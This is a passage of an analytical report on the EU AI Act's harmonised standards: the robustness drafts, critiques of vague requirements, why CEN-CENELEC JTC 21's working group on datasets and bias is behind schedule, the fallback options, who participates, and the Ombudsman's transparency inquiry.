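The main source on robustness is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. Part 1, a technical report that JTC 21 has adopted, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls under changed conditions. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods in more detail, and part 3, which was at ballot until April 2026, does the same for statistical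 methods.

Part 1 is an informative report, so it cannot satisfy the Commission's request. The 2024 dashboard recorded the need for another document, but noted that little more content was available "since this is the frontier of research at the moment". The series also covers only neural networks. In 2024 the committee was considering a further part on other algorithms, but had not decided whether it needed one to meet the request.

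WG 4's framework is meant to supply the general requirements on accuracy and robustness. Catalogues list these requirements under different part numbers because WG 4 reorganised the prEN 18229 series during 2026. In February, part 2 was "Accuracy and robustness". By July, Portail Qualité listed part 1 as logging, part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight. The newest records, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and its companion entry, add accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

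Some older references are now misleading. DIN's entry for part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although the scope it lists covers only transparency. The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also directs readers to part 2 under its old title.

### Are the drafts specific enough?

In their February 2025 review of all the drafts, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service, found problems mainly with:

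- the level of detail in the technical requirements;
- how the standards worked together;
- their structure and scope.

The Commission's public summary does not break these findings down by draft, so it is unclear how much of the criticism applied to WG 3's drafts. The drafts have also changed since then. For example, the trustworthiness framework is now divided into five parts, which changes at least its structure and scope, though the public record does not connect this change to the review.

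Outside critics have made a similar complaint. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, described JTC 21's standards as "procedure- and documentation-oriented" and suggested that a benchmarking institute could add more substantive ones. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the robustness texts leave too much for providers to interpret, and that a useful standard has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable and under which disturbances.

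They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images, both neural networks of the same general type. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, against six kinds of deliberate attack on its input images, each at three strengths. They trained the other, which detects tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both tests compared the same performance measure before and after the change, but a system could withstand every attack and still fail on patients from another country.

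According to Tamponi and colleagues, the JRC has also called for guidance on setting acceptable thresholds for different robustness methods. In a 2024 report, it asked for a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wanted the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. That seems too pessimistic, because a general standard can prescribe how to choose and run a test without requiring everyone to use the same one.

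Readers can check the criticism against ISO/IEC 24970, because a substantial part of its text is public. Many of its requirements are conditional. Logs must make it possible to trace connections between events if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Timestamps must be as accurate "as appropriate for the type of the event". The public clauses set no minimum logging frequency or maximum timing error.

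They do require the provider to explain and justify, in the technical documentation, its criteria for relevant events, the accuracy of timestamps and any limits on storage. The provider must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. An auditor can challenge a weak justification but has no fixed limit to compare it with.

One recruitment provider could log every score and every decision by a recruiter, while another logs only software errors and weekly averages, and both could write a plausible justification. If a rejected applicant complained, only the first provider could reconstruct what happened. The later clauses on required information or prEN 18229-1 may rule out the second approach. Judging by its public text alone, ISO/IEC 24970 seems unlikely to meet the Commission's criterion of leaving no room for arbitrary choices.

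The usual defence is that a standard for every sector cannot set a single error rate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that the Act relies on each provider's risk management system to determine, for instance, which statistical properties are "appropriate" for its data. A single limit could also be misleading. Suppose a standard allowed at most 5% errors, and a hospital used a system to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them had. A system that declared everyone healthy would miss all 100 patients but still pass, because it would be wrong in only 1% of cases.

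The type of error matters too. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out. A shop may accept some false alarms to catch most thieves, although customers who are wrongly stopped might object to that trade-off.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants one number for all high-risk systems. It doesn't answer the more modest demand for requirements that two competent testers would apply in the same way. A general standard could still specify:

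- how to calculate each metric, and how to report its margin of error;
- which disturbances to consider for images, text or tabular data;
- how to derive an acceptable error rate from the risk assessment;
- what evidence a provider needs to depart from the recommended method.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's first standardisation request similarly required standards to contain concrete, verifiable specifications and testing procedures. Where standards could not cover every purpose, they had to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. Judging by its scope, ISO/IEC 23282 comes closest to meeting these requirements among WG 3's international texts. The 24029 series also offers methods, but for a narrower class of systems.

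Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards and adding documents for particular domains, supported by a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could help update. The repository could keep up with research much better than a standard that takes years to revise. But its contents would carry no presumption of conformity, and the domain standards would add work for a committee that is already behind schedule.

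Thresholds may get more attention in WG 4's accuracy standard. In 2024 the committee considered a separate project on how to define accuracy thresholds, but decided to include the subject in the trustworthiness framework. It noted that it still had to agree on the scope and depth with the Commission and the JRC. The subject presumably now belongs in prEN 18229-4. The scope given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers requirements and guidance on accuracy for systems in any sector, but does not mention thresholds.

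## Why are the standards late, and who has a say in them?

By early December 2026, 19 months after the deadline in the Commission's first request, neither of WG 3's main drafts had become a standard. The bias draft is further along. DIN dates its draft edition November 2026, and standards bodies usually publish a draft when its public enquiry opens, so the enquiry has probably begun. If it opened in November, the 12-week enquiry cannot produce a result before late January 2027.

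| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery under the first request | April 2025 | Missed; in June 2025 Davenport was still asking for help with both drafts |
| Working drafts | December 2025 | By December the target was "late 2025, early 2026"; WG 3 reviewed both texts in Delft in early January |
| Submission to the Commission | 15 June 2026 | Actual date unknown; both drafts still in development in July |
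| Delivery under the second request | August 2026 | Missed |
| Key AI Act standards available | Last quarter of 2026 | Bias: draft edition in November; datasets: no draft edition listed |

The three-day Delft workshop covered both drafts in depth, according to ETUC. WG 3 was still adjusting them in February. After the committee's March consultation on another bias draft, less than three months remained before the June target.

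### Why WG 3 fell behind

The standards are late partly because the law came late. The European Commission says in its second request for standards that the first was based on a proposal for the Act. The final Act appeared only nine months before the April 2025 deadline. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about that long just to get from the start of its enquiry to publication, so the deadline was probably never realistic.

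WG 3 is behind other parts of JTC 21, and the late law does not explain why. WG 2 worked from the same Act, under the same consensus rules, and agreed unanimously on its quality management draft on 14 October 2025. In November, ETUC reported that WG 3 only "tentatively" expected working drafts on datasets and bias in December.

Commission officials told JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen that month that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. That explanation fits WG 3 well, since ETUC's report on the meeting has the note "More contributions needed" beside the dataset draft. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, so a convenor can ask for a clause on representativeness but cannot order anyone to write it. WG 3 also had less to build on. Companies have used quality management standards since the 1980s, whereas finding a measure of representativeness that works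 for any dataset is closer to a research problem.

Consensus takes time because the working group has to deal with every objection. In late 2025, WG 2 was working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration on its risk management draft alone. But the largest known set of comments, the 1,288 on EN 18286, arrived during the enquiry stage. WG 3's main drafts had apparently not reached that stage when they missed their deadlines, so WG 3 probably still has most of its comments to deal with.

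Reviews by the Commission have also cost time, at least in other groups:

- The Commission found that WG 5's cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite.
- WG 4 expected the enquiry on its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to open on 23 January 2026. It submitted the text to the Commission first, and the enquiry opened in May on a version that covered only logging.

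The Commission told the Copenhagen meeting that every requested standard would get such a review. The reviews may account for some of the five months between WG 3's June target and the November edition of the bias draft, but they may save time later because a fault is easier to correct in a draft than in a published standard.

The shortage of people and existing material is the best-supported explanation for WG 3's delay. The other causes affected the whole committee, yet some of its groups finished their drafts earlier.

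### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their standards programmes, intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

Two weeks later the boards adopted what CEN and CENELEC called an "exceptional package of measures", which made two changes to the normal procedure. The aim was to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

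First, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The announcement did not name the six, but WG 3's dataset and bias drafts were probably among them because they were at such an early stage.

Second, a draft that passes its enquiry can be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

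Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about these decisions. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took their concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

Both changes have drawbacks, though. A small group of people who are already active will write faster than a full working group, but newcomers and organisations with little staff time will have less influence on the text. Normally, a national body can vote for a draft and expect the working group to consider its comments before the final text. Under the new rule, which skips the formal vote, those comments may have to wait for the second edition, so a body with serious objections has a good reason to vote against the draft.

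### EN 18286 as a test case

The quality management standard was the first of the requested texts to go through an enquiry under these rules. Despite unanimous agreement in WG 2, the national bodies rejected the draft. The shortcut applies only after a positive result, so the revised text needed a formal vote before it was published in July 2026. If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it with all 1,288 comments unresolved.

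According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026. If so, the Commission's February statement that it had cited no standard for the AI Act is out of date.

Going by that date, EN 18286 took just under 12 months from the opening of its enquiry to citation, including a failed vote. At the same pace:

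- **Bias (prEN 18283):** if the enquiry opened in November 2026, citation would follow in October or November 2027.
- **Datasets (prEN 18284):** for citation by 2 December 2027, when the Act's duties begin for the first high-risk systems, the enquiry would have to open by mid-December 2026.

A successful enquiry could save several months, because EN 18286 took about half a year to go from the end of its enquiry to publication. But bias and data quality raise harder technical questions than quality management, and the comments could take longer to resolve. EN 18286 also shows that agreement among a working group's experts poorly predicts how the national bodies will vote.

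Even citation in November 2027 would come late for many providers. A company can rewrite a procedure in a few weeks, but if it learns that its data underrepresent older job applicants, it may have to collect more data, label them and retrain its system.

### The new dates and the fallback options

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026 to the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start depend on the availability of standards and other support. The final rules instead postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council approved the revised rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

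The postponement gave WG 3 more time, but its standards may still not be ready. If they are not, providers will have to show compliance with Article 10 without them.

Common specifications are the main legal alternative to harmonised standards. The Commission can adopt them if, for example, the standards organisations miss the deadline in a request or their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only while no harmonised standard for the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal. A provider that follows common specifications gets a presumption of conformity, as it would with a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which gives it a stronger reason to comply than it would have with a voluntary standard.

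WG 3's missed deadline appears to meet one of these conditions. In February 2026, however, the European Commission preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 because it valued the consensus of industry and society behind a standard. It noted that any alternative would have to be ready before the duties apply. Guidance would be quicker to produce but creates no presumption of conformity. If the Commission wrote common specifications, it would face the same shortage of expertise that it blames for the delay.

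In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. The think tank OpenForum Europe welcomed its publication (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the changes would speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the new regulation will probably come too late for the current drafts.

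### Who takes part?

Formally, the national standards bodies decide, because only they vote on a draft. In practice, the experts who attend the working groups have a lot of influence, especially when few people are available to write. Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission disagree about who these experts are.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its complaint that "a few large companies" dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It relied on a survey that the committee's inclusiveness task group began in March 2025.

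The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, a response rate of 75%. ETUC, whose representative chairs the task group, warned that the results might not represent the whole committee. If 74 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry and all 49 people who did not respond worked for companies, the non-industry share of the full committee would be only 38%. At least 98 respondents, or 67%, would have to come from outside industry to guarantee a non-industry majority on the full committee.

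The Commission counts "independents" on the non-industry side and does not give their share separately. But a self-employed consultant might earn most of their income from the technology industry. Counting even a modest number of independents as industry could reverse a narrow majority. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent.

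The two claims are also about different things. A headcount does not show who writes the clauses, attends every meeting or has colleagues in several national delegations. A few large companies could have the most influence even if most of the committee's members come from elsewhere.

There are no public figures on which interests are represented in WG 3. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on this for JTC 21, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

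More is known about the organisations that represent particular groups. EU law provides funding for four of them, known as Annex III organisations after the part of Regulation 1025/2012 that sets their criteria:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year, all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Holds the convenorship of WG 2 |
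| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

ANEC gives WG 3 at least some consumer representation. Other non-profit groups also take part in JTC 21, including Equinet, which represents national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. But according to the Commission, the Annex III organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills. They also have no vote, so they can change a draft at the enquiry only by persuading national bodies.

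The Commission considers a strong industry presence reasonable. Standards need technical knowledge, and companies will be their main users. Excluding company experts would make WG 3's shortage worse. The case for broader membership is that these standards involve more than engineering decisions. As in the recruitment example, someone has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept, and the people affected by those choices may see them differently from the companies that sell the system.

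The European Commission (2025) acknowledged part of this problem in its answers to Corporate Europe Observatory. It said that including fundamental rights in product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", and pointed to the request's provisions on inclusiveness and fundamental rights expertise.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had first asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of WG 2. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In August the Commission answered the request, saying it held no such documents. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These rules would make affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents public, and require a better balance of interests.

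European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned an earlier statement that the Commission was not responsible for the content of standards or how the organisations produce them. She found this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings on harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court held that the Commission must subject the organisations' work to "detailed monitoring", and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it described the Commission's role in the system as central.

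In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, but said it could not interfere in the technical content. It also opposed most of the proposed transparency rules. It argued that a rule like the one for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude companies that provide AI systems. It extended its argument about drafts to agendas and minutes, and said that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

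The argument about conflicts of interest is convincing against a ban on company experts, but much less so against disclosure, because an expert can name an employer and still take part. CEN and CENELEC earn money from selling standards, so the commercial argument for secrecy is also stronger for drafts than for a list of affiliations. Yet under the current code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who else took part, or who they work for, without consent, unless the official minutes include the information.

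In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, sent a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosing finished standards also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

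The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put this request in its headline.

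The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The decision therefore does not give the public access to WG 3's minutes or membership list. People outside the process can comment on the bias draft during its enquiry but have no right to know who employs the experts who wrote it.
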